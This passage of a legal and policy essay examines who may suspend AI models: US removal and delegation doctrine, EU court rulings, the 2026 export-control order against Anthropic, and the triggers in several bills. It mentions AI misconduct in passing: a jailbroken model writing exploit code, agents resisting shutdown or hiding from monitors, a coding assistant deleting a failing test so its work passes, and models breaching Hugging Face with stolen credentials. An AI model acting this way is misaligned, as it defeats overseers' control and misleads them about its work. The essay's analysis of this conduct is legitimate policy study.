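The ruling may also affect staff below the commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that its language was "exceptionally broad" and contained no exception for civil-service protections, though other precedents still protect federal workers. If workers lost those protections too, an administration could dismiss the testers who found a model dangerous as easily as the official who signed the order to suspend it.

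On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, deciding by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a member of its board, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, alleging false statements on mortgage documents. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court reasoned that "cause" for dismissal has to imply unfitness for the post, and that wanting a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. It also reasoned that the president had to explain the evidence, give Cook a way to respond and set a deadline before dismissing her. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports Justice Brett Kavanaugh's comment that the president might still lawfully remove Cook for cause.

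Roberts justified the exception by history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, operated outside the president's full control, and the Federal Reserve follows in their tradition. The argument from credible commitment would apply to an AI commission as well as to a central bank, but the Court tied its exception to the old banks. An AI commission has no such predecessor, and it is hard to see how a lawyer could extend the banks' history to cover one.

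### The European courts' answer

European judges heard nearly the same argument about accountability and rejected it. A 1995 EU directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments supervised the offices that checked how private companies handled personal data, and could correct those offices' decisions. When the European Commission sued, Germany replied that officials must answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to the voters. German lawyers call this the chain of legitimation. James Madison called it "the chain of dependence" in a 1789 speech that Roberts quoted in *Slaughter*.

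In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided on 9 March 2010, the EU Court of Justice ruled against Germany and gave practical reasons for independence. A state government may want lenient treatment for a company because it does business with the company, because its tax office or police want the company's data, or because the company employs many local people. The judges thought the mere risk of political influence was enough to do harm, since an office might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisors.

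The judges held that the principle of democracy does not require every public authority to be subordinate to a minister. Parliament or the government can appoint an authority's leaders, the legislature defines its powers, and the law can make it report to parliament. Courts can check that its decisions are lawful. Parliament therefore keeps some influence, and the judges thought a complete absence of parliamentary influence inconceivable.

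These controls apply mostly before and after a decision. None lets an elected representative reverse a lawful decision to suspend a particular chatbot. Roberts finds this unacceptable because executive power must always answer to the president. The European judges accept it as long as elected legislators have written the rules and someone can enforce them. The disagreement comes partly from the texts, since the US Constitution gives executive power to one person, while the EU treaties now require independent data protection authorities. But the two courts also disagree about what voters are entitled to control.

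The Court of Justice went further in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided on 2 September 2021. EU energy law reserved certain decisions, including how to calculate charges for using electricity and gas networks, for an independent national regulator, but German legislation let the federal government set binding rules on those decisions. Germany argued that such important choices belonged to elected institutions. The Court held that EU legislation itself came from a democratic process, and that the regulator had to be independent of political bodies, including national legislatures. It found this compatible with democracy partly because detailed EU rules limited the regulator's discretion and kept it from making political choices. Germany changed its energy law in 2023.

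That last reason limits how far the ruling helps an AI commission. A commission that checked models against risk limits set by legislators would resemble the energy regulator. If it decided for itself how much danger was worth a given benefit, it would make the kind of choice the judges said the energy regulator could not make.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allows independent supervision only under certain conditions. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks, and a group of Germans complained that this removed it from democratic control. The court dismissed the complaints in its banking union judgment of 30 July 2019, but agreed that the independence of the ECB and the national supervisors lowers the level of democratic legitimation. It held that a legislature may accept this reduction only within limits, with a justification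 and with other forms of control to compensate for it.

The judges found enough compensation in court review and in the ECB's duties to account for its work. The ECB sends its annual report on supervision to national parliaments and must answer their written questions, and a parliament can invite a member of the supervisory board to a discussion. The judges also insisted on a strict reading of the powers EU law had transferred.

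This approach suggests that an AI commission should face stronger controls the more discretion it has. If it can order a two-week halt based on a published test, an annual report and a right of appeal might be enough. If it can halt a training run on a general finding of danger, parliament could reasonably ask for a report on every order and for the commissioners to appear in person. However, questioning commissioners afterwards does not lift a suspension, and it does little good when they cannot discuss the evidence in public.

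### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Under the American approach, the power to suspend AI systems belongs with an official whom the president can dismiss. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, one such official, used that power a little over two weeks before the *Slaughter* ruling.

Anthropic released two models with the same underlying capabilities. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extensive safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected organisations. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter imposing export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's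 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models worldwide, including for American users, whom the order did not mention.

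The government cited national security as its reason. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that they bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to look for software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code to demonstrate a vulnerability.

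Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It said the letter gave no details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated its support for a legal power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

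Later in June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick credited Anthropic's work with the government for "significant progress". The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and access returned on 1 July. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that officials had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment across the U.S. Government". The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

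The government can point to results. Anthropic added new filters, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested, and which the company said would block the techniques in the Amazon report 99.9% of the time, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. The filters were expected to block some harmless coding requests as well. Anthropic also promised officials access to future models before release. Bove recounts a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, so the order may not have been the government's first step. Officials also had a reason not to publish a working method of attack.

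Critics accepted much of this but objected to how the department acted. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, calls the order unilateral and opaque. The department had published no standard, and it acted against one company although rivals' models may have been similar. A large group of cybersecurity experts protested that the government had, without a compelling justification, weakened the defenders who relied on the models.

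In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently criticizes Trump, concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to what followed. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. In August officials finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not make it public. The Center argues that a secret system would let a president give an allied political party early access to a model and make its opponents wait.

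The episode complicates the accountability argument in *Slaughter*, because a vote against the president could not have been an informed judgement on the order. Voters knew whom to blame, since Lutnick had signed the letters and Trump could have dismissed him, but they did not know whether the order was justified. Only the government had seen all its evidence, and the other account came from a company with a commercial interest in reopening. Halting Fable 5 did little for security if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, but it may have been wise if officials knew of something worse.

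The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its designation as a supply-chain risk, so a decision by independent commissioners whom the president could not dismiss would have looked less like retaliation. But independent commissioners could also send an unexplained letter on a Friday evening. The missing standard and missing reasons were defects in the legal power the department used, and Congress could correct them without making the decision-maker independent.

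### Private verifiers with a public licence

With an independent federal commission ruled out, Wilf-Townsend proposes recovering some of the lost independence outside government. Private organisations, licensed and overseen by a federal agency, would assess the developers. Such proposals predate *Slaughter*, and their usual justification was that private firms can pay technical staff more and change their methods faster than an agency can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have described a "regulatory market" in which licensed assessors compete.

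Wilf-Townsend more recently argues that a private assessor is harder for a president to command. A politician might influence it at licence renewal but could not direct its daily work or dismiss its leaders by letter. The public could also compare its findings with the government's claims, which no outsider could do in June. This protection would not benefit only the companies. If a few developers become national champions, a president may want to shield one from enforcement, and an assessor with a long licence could object. Wilf-Townsend does not claim that assessors would be fully independent, and thinks full independence would be a mistake because the public needs some control over such an important industry.

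The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed version of this idea, in which independent verification organisations would assess every "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each such developer would have to retain an assessor and give it unredacted records at any time. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the assessors remained independent of the industry.

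A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. The Secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that most senior posts require. The U.S. House bill text requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on certain findings, such as that an assessor has lost its independence from the industry or uses obsolete methods. An assessor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice, an exception that gives assessors a reason to report problems.

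Supporters like the flexibility. The advocacy group Fathom praises the bill for letting competing assessors improve their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke a licence. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues against writing detailed technical standards into law.

The arrangement is weaker as a substitute for an independent commission. An assessor could refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, but the Secretary could decline to act. According to the sponsors' summary, the Secretary could also halt a model without a referral. Assessors would therefore only inform the decision. This probably helps the scheme survive a challenge under *Slaughter*, because the president keeps control of the officials who decide.

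It also raises the delegation problem again. Under the bill's standard, a private firm would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of each. Waldron's citizen can at least vote against the president who keeps the Secretary in office, but she has no similar power over the firm.

### What happens when companies choose their auditors

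The main practical danger is that assessors will please the companies that hire them. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a change to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, a factory hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution and report to the state regulator.

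The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The economists chose 233 of them at random for a new system, while the rest kept the old one. In the new system, the regulator assigned auditors by lottery, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Because honest reports gave the regulator something to act on, the factories they visited also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

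The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem with rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and with the threat of losing a licence. But a developer would still hire its own assessor, as the factories did. The incentive could be stronger than in Gujarat, because very few companies would meet the bill's threshold, and an assessor that lost one client might lose much of its income.

In the United States, a public lottery among licensed assessors would also prevent the president from influencing who assesses each developer, and it would stop developers from shopping for leniency. If the Under Secretary made the choice, a president could have harsh assessors assigned to critics and lenient ones to friends. A lottery requires several competent assessors, however, and the field may not have them for some time.

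The Gujarat results apply only partly to AI. The economists changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the lottery would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon. An engineer can take a second reading at a chimney, but two honest teams testing a model might disagree, and neither could be sure it had found the worst the model could do. A second team could still repeat a random sample of tests and catch an assessor who had invented results.

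### State bodies

*Slaughter* interprets the part of the federal Constitution that concerns the president, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own commissioners from dismissal. States have a long tradition of dividing executive power. Roberts notes that in the years after independence most governors could act only with the consent of a council, and today most states elect an attorney general separately from the governor. A state court could still read its state's constitution the way Roberts read the federal one.

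California's Public Utilities Commission licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers and can suspend their permits. The governor appoints its five commissioners for staggered six-year terms but cannot dismiss them. Only the legislature can, by a two-thirds vote of each chamber, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. The head of the Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the robotaxi company Cruise, has no such protection.

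The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created by ballot measure in 2020, divides the power of dismissal instead of restricting it. The governor appoints two of its five board members, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. They can dismiss their own appointees at will, but none of them can dismiss a majority of the board. Congress could not copy this arrangement for a federal AI commission, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that members of Congress may not appoint officials who enforce the law.

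Some states have begun with verification. According to Wilf-Townsend, in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has set up a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations. Either state could later give a protected commission the power to act on the results.

Federal law may rule out a state commission. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing and verification duties on developers. Its exceptions, such as those for laws protecting minors and rules on how AI is used, would probably not cover a commission that audited frontier developers. The revision that Trahan summarised in November would instead leave more protective state laws in place. Even without a federal ban, developers could argue in court that a state was burdening interstate trade.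 A state commission would also lack the classified intelligence that can show whether a foreign government is already exploiting a model.

A state commission also raises a democratic problem, because its orders could affect people in other states. Companies can usually block users by location, so an order from California need not switch a model off in Texas. But a developer with its offices and staff in California could not easily avoid a halt to training there, and the halt would delay the model for everybody, including Texans, who would have had no vote for the legislators who wrote the commission's mandate.

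## What may trigger a suspension

Legislators can answer part of the democratic objection to an independent body by setting the tolerable risk themselves and leaving the body to judge whether a model exceeds it. How well this works depends on the wording of the trigger for suspension. The facts about a new AI system are usually uncertain, and whoever resolves the uncertainty may also end up making the political choice of how much risk to tolerate.

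### Splitting the decision

A simple formula shows how the work could be divided. A halt is justified when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the system will cause a certain harm if it keeps running, L is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of halting. Suppose, with invented figures, that L is $100 billion and C is $1.5 billion. If p is 2%, the expected loss is $2 billion and the halt is worth its cost. If p is 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the system should keep running. The break-even probability is C divided by L, or 1.5%.

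L and C depend on many value choices, such as how many dollars a death counts for and whether lost wages or harm to foreigners count at all. Legislators can make these choices before any case arises, and the break-even probability then follows by arithmetic. That leaves the commission to estimate p, which looks like a job for testers.

Suppose the commission asks five competent teams to estimate p, and they answer 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 6%. The average, 1.94%, justifies a halt, but the median, 1%, does not. The choice between them decides whether millions of people lose the system, though no team has expressed a view about how much danger the public should bear. A commissioner who distrusts the industry can pick the average and describe the decision as purely technical. Legislators can limit this discretion by also fixing how the commission must combine conflicting estimates and which side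 prevails when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

The formula needs two refinements. First, a halt prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. If a rival's model gives attackers much the same help, halting one model might lower the probability only from 2% to 1%, which prevents $1 billion in expected harm but costs $1.5 billion. Anthropic made this kind of argument in its June complaint about GPT-5.5. Second, milder orders cost less. Closing a model to anonymous accounts might cost $50 million, and would be worth doing if it cut the probability by more than 0.05 percentage points. The formula is consistent with the German judges' scale, on which milder measures need weaker evidence.

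### What the American bills count as enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a frontier model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition sets a minimum harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. (The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the figure as "50+", but under the bill text exactly 50 would not be enough.) The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

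- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or a user.

Congress would set a minimum for L and leave the rest of the formula open. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", with no numerical threshold, and "imminent" means only present or impending. The trigger does not include C. If a halt costs $1.5 billion and the harm is just over the $1 billion minimum, the halt is not worth its cost even when the harm is certain. The Secretary could still order it, or could decline, because the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" act.

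The bill requires only the private verification organisations to weigh benefits against risks, and the Secretary has no duty to do so when halting a model. The drafters may reasonably have wanted an emergency power that officials could use without first commissioning an economic study. But this leaves the weighing, the most political part of the decision, to one person's discretion.

The bill sets some rules for the evidence. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the Secretary must apply them to the model before making the finding and attach the results. Choosing a method in advance makes it harder to pick whichever estimate suits the outcome. But the emergency provisions don't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a provisional order can be issued before anyone has applied them.

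Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act sets nearly the same minimum harm. According to Reuters, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft covers fewer sources of harm, as the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government apparently couldn't block a model for helping somebody make nerve gas. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

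The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow a suspension only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealment of the system's capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

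That last term covers any case in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill lists four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. Because these are only examples, the definition may reach much further. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which would clearly rule out a nationwide shutdown over a deleted test. But proportionality is also a matter of judgement, so the Secretary's discretion shifts from whether to act to how far to go.

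The thresholds also imply a dollar value for a life. The FRONTIER Act treats 50 deaths as roughly equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per death. The Kill Switch Act treats 10 deaths as equivalent to $100 million, or $10 million per death. The drafters probably chose round numbers without calculating these values. Still, legislators set the figures in public, so voters who think they are wrong know whom to contact.

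Congress would also be making choices by leaving harms out. Suppose a companion chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over two years. That is four times the FRONTIER Act's figure of 50 deaths, but the suicides did not come from a single incident or by any of the routes the bill lists. Congress is entitled to leave such deaths to other laws. An independent commission that suspended the chatbot because the death toll exceeded 50 would be replacing Congress's choice with its own.

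### Who can move the line

A precise trigger can become outdated, so the bills let officials adjust parts of it. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that figure by regulation but could not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, only Congress could bring it under the Act. This leaves the expansion of government power to elected legislators, but the model would not be covered until they acted.

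The Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, run by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of both the companies and the systems every year. A future Secretary could use this broad power to cover far more of the industry, or far less, than the members who voted for the bill intended.

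A different proposal has no harm threshold. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

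Here the trigger is the release itself. Nobody has to prove an imminent catastrophe, because the model is not yet on the market and C is lower when no hospital relies on it. The reviewers belong to the Defense Department and are not independent. Outsiders would also find their judgements harder to check than a finding about deaths or financial losses, because an intelligence agency's "recommendation" has no threshold that a voter could read.

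### Europe's broader grounds

Article 79 of the EU's AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as one that exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended or foreseeable use, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for deaths or damage. If the evaluation shows that the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority must order a remedy. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand measures for a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

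Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about "systemic risk" in the EU. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Article's only condition for this stronger measure is the general one that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

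These grounds cover much that the American bills leave out, including the companion chatbot if it endangers users' health. They also give the authority more of the choice, because it sets L, C and p itself when it decides what risk is "acceptable".

### One incident under four laws

Suppose a logistics company uses a commercial AI agent to manage its orders. An engineer notices strange purchases and instructs the agent to shut down, but the agent blocks the instruction and continues for several hours. The company and its suppliers lose $200 million. Nobody is hurt. Assume the developer is large enough for every law to apply.

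| Law | What officials must find | Could they halt the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | That a covered incident has occurred | Yes, if a halt is proportionate |
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Only if the next incident could be much worse |
| AEGIS draft | A similar risk, which a judge must accept | Less likely |
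| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | Probably |

The incident meets the Kill Switch Act's test in two ways, because the agent interfered with a shutdown instruction and caused more than $100 million in unintended damage. Homeland Security could have acted on the interference alone, even if the engineer had cut the power before any orders went out.

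The $200 million in damage is well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the test concerns future risk. The agent evaded a user's control, which is one of the routes the Act lists. The Secretary would still have to find that the same behaviour could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident, perhaps because a bank or a port uses the same agent. Honest officials might disagree about that forecast. The developer would have to report the episode in any case, since loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" whatever the damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the Commerce Department would learn about many events on which it could not act.

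The AEGIS draft adds a difficulty because, as Reuters describes it, a suspension requires that the model evaded its *developer's* controls, and this agent defied a customer. A Commerce Department lawyer could argue that the off switch is one of the developer's controls because the developer promised customers a working one, but the judge might not agree.

In Europe, companies' financial losses do not obviously threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a national authority may have no breach to find because EU negotiators postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission would be in a stronger position. The AI Act's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, so the Commission could evaluate the model and ask for restrictions without waiting for $1 billion of damage.

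Different facts would reverse some of these answers. If testers found that a model gave amateurs reliable instructions for making a pathogen, and nobody had yet used them, the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft would both allow a halt. The Kill Switch Act would not, because nothing would have happened yet. The July breach at Hugging Face is a less clear case. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get in. The breach began in a test, so the Kill Switch Act might not have covered it, but the Secretary could at least have considered under the FRONTIER Act whether a repeat would be catastrophic.

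A past incident is easier to prove than a future one, which makes the Kill Switch Act's approach attractive for a body whose members voters cannot remove. The commissioners would need to use logs and witnesses to establish what a system did, much as a court does. But this approach does not protect the first victims, and in an AI-assisted epidemic the first incident may cause most of the harm.

### How vague may an American mandate be?

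Courts also limit how much discretion a legislature can delegate, though the limit is loose in the United States. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its power to make law, and since 1928 the Supreme Court has applied it by asking whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. The Court has struck down federal statutes for giving the executive too much discretion in only two cases, both in 1935. In one, *Schechter Poultry*, Congress had let the president approve codes of conduct for entire industries with almost no standard to follow.

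Since then the justices have accepted very general language. In 1943 they upheld a law that required the Federal Communications Commission to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) they upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and read the law as forbidding officials to consider the cost of compliance. Congress can therefore remove C from the formula. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court kept the intelligible-principle test by six votes to three. The dissenters wanted a stricter test.

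Each of the American proposals would almost certainly pass, and so might a commission with the power to suspend any model "in the public interest", at least on this ground. So the doctrine does little for Waldron's citizen, because a mandate can be constitutional and still let people she cannot vote out decide how much danger she should live with.

The major questions doctrine has more effect. It requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress before claiming a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used it to hold that a general provision of clean-air law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to other sources. An agency that stretched an old consumer-protection or product-safety law to halt the country's leading AI models would face the same problem.

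The doctrine's effect on export controls is less clear. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June, citing national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. Anyone challenging a similar order would have to persuade the justices that switching off a product for American customers is mainly a domestic matter.

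A statute written for this purpose solves this by naming the power. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule would go further by allowing another law to create an exception only if it expressly refers to the Act's emergency provisions. In effect, Congress would write its own major questions rule for frontier models. The rule would protect developers from improvised orders. It would also protect Congress, because a president could not use a vaguer law to avoid the Act's thresholds.

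### Meroni, short selling and the Commission

European judges set a stricter limit, at least in principle. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let private-law bodies run a fund that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled for an Italian steelmaker that had challenged its bill. It held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria. The Court reasoned that wide discretion would replace the choices of the accountable institution with those of its delegate.

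The closest precedent for an AI suspension body is the EU Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in case C-270/12. EU legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, the power to ban short selling in an emergency. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom argued that ESMA would be making political choices about markets. The Court disagreed because the legislation limited the power. ESMA could act only if there was a threat to the orderly working of markets or the stability of the financial system, the threat had effects across borders, and national authorities had failed to deal with it. ESMA also had to consult other bodies, and its bans were temporary.

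An independent EU agency that could suspend AI models would probably be lawful if legislators drafted its mandate in the same way. But the ruling is a little too generous to settle the question of legitimacy. "Stability of the financial system" is not a measurement, and economists disagree about whether a wave of selling threatens it. The Court seems to have been satisfied that the legislation contained conditions, without asking how much judgement they require.

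Andrea Palumbo, a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks the AI Act goes beyond what these rulings allow. Palumbo's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* groups the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because both require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Commission's supervision. The protected interests include public health, public security and "society as a whole", and EU law defines few of them. A company or an official therefore has to decide what an interest means, then whether a model threatens it, and then how to weigh it against people's rights.

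Palumbo reads the case law as requiring EU legislators to make such choices themselves. Under these rulings, only they may balance conflicting interests in controversial matters or set the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. In one case, the Court held that legislators had to decide what powers border guards should have over people they intercept at sea. Palumbo also warns that decisions may become arbitrary without objective criteria, and that the public may not be able to tell whether a restriction came from a company or from official pressure on it.

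The critique is strong when applied to the more political interests, such as healthy public debate, because Europeans disagree about what that looks like and testing a model cannot settle the disagreement. It is weaker for goals that almost everyone shares, such as preventing epidemics. A Commission request to withdraw a model that helps people cause an epidemic involves less political discretion, though the Commission would still choose what probability is tolerable. The EU courts have not yet ruled on the AI Act's version of systemic risk, but they may accept it, as they accepted "stability of the financial system".

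The code of practice narrows the problem by concentrating on a few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But independent experts drafted it, with developers and others taking part, and legislators never voted on it. The Commission's critics can fairly reply that the wrong people have now made the political choice. EU legislators could answer Palumbo by moving such a list into the Act, but they would then have to amend it whenever a new danger appeared.

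### Breaking a rule and doing harm

A legislature can make the breach of a rule the trigger for suspension, so that the regulator does not have to predict harm. California's rules for driverless cars, revised in April 2026, let emergency officials send a company an electronic order to clear an area, and its cars must then leave or avoid the area within two minutes. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, a violation can lead to a restricted or suspended permit.

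In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. The DMV answers to the governor and is not an independent body. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A human driver who did either would be breaking traffic law. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, so the November incidents came after the company had supposedly fixed the problem.

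The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and on 11 November barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The cars may still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The restriction will last until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no car had crashed, but it stopped freeway rides in other states as well.

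Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars. If Waymo's 82% figure is right, its cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If the DMV had shut down the whole service and every passenger had switched to a human driver, there would have been 82 more injury crashes over that distance. On a net-harm test, the DMV should have left the cars on the road.

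The DMV still had a good case for acting. An average over all roads reveals little about the danger to a worker standing in a closed lane, where accidents may be too rare to show up in crash statistics until somebody dies. The worker also gains nothing from the safer rides that passengers get elsewhere in the city. A car that repeats a mistake after its maker has corrected it gives some reason to expect a third. The breaches were also easy to establish, because a camera can show whether a car entered a closure, while nobody knows how many injuries a freeway ban will cause or prevent.

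Breach of a rule is a more suitable trigger than net harm for officials whom voters cannot remove, because the rule-maker has already weighed the risk. However, strict enforcement can take a system off the road even if it saves lives overall. The DMV reduced this problem by closing only the part of the service where the failures occurred. The AI Act makes a similar distinction between triggers, since Article 79 depends on a breach and Article 82 does not. A mandate with both grounds could let the body quickly impose a narrow remedy for a breach, but require strong evidence of net harm before it shuts down the whole system.

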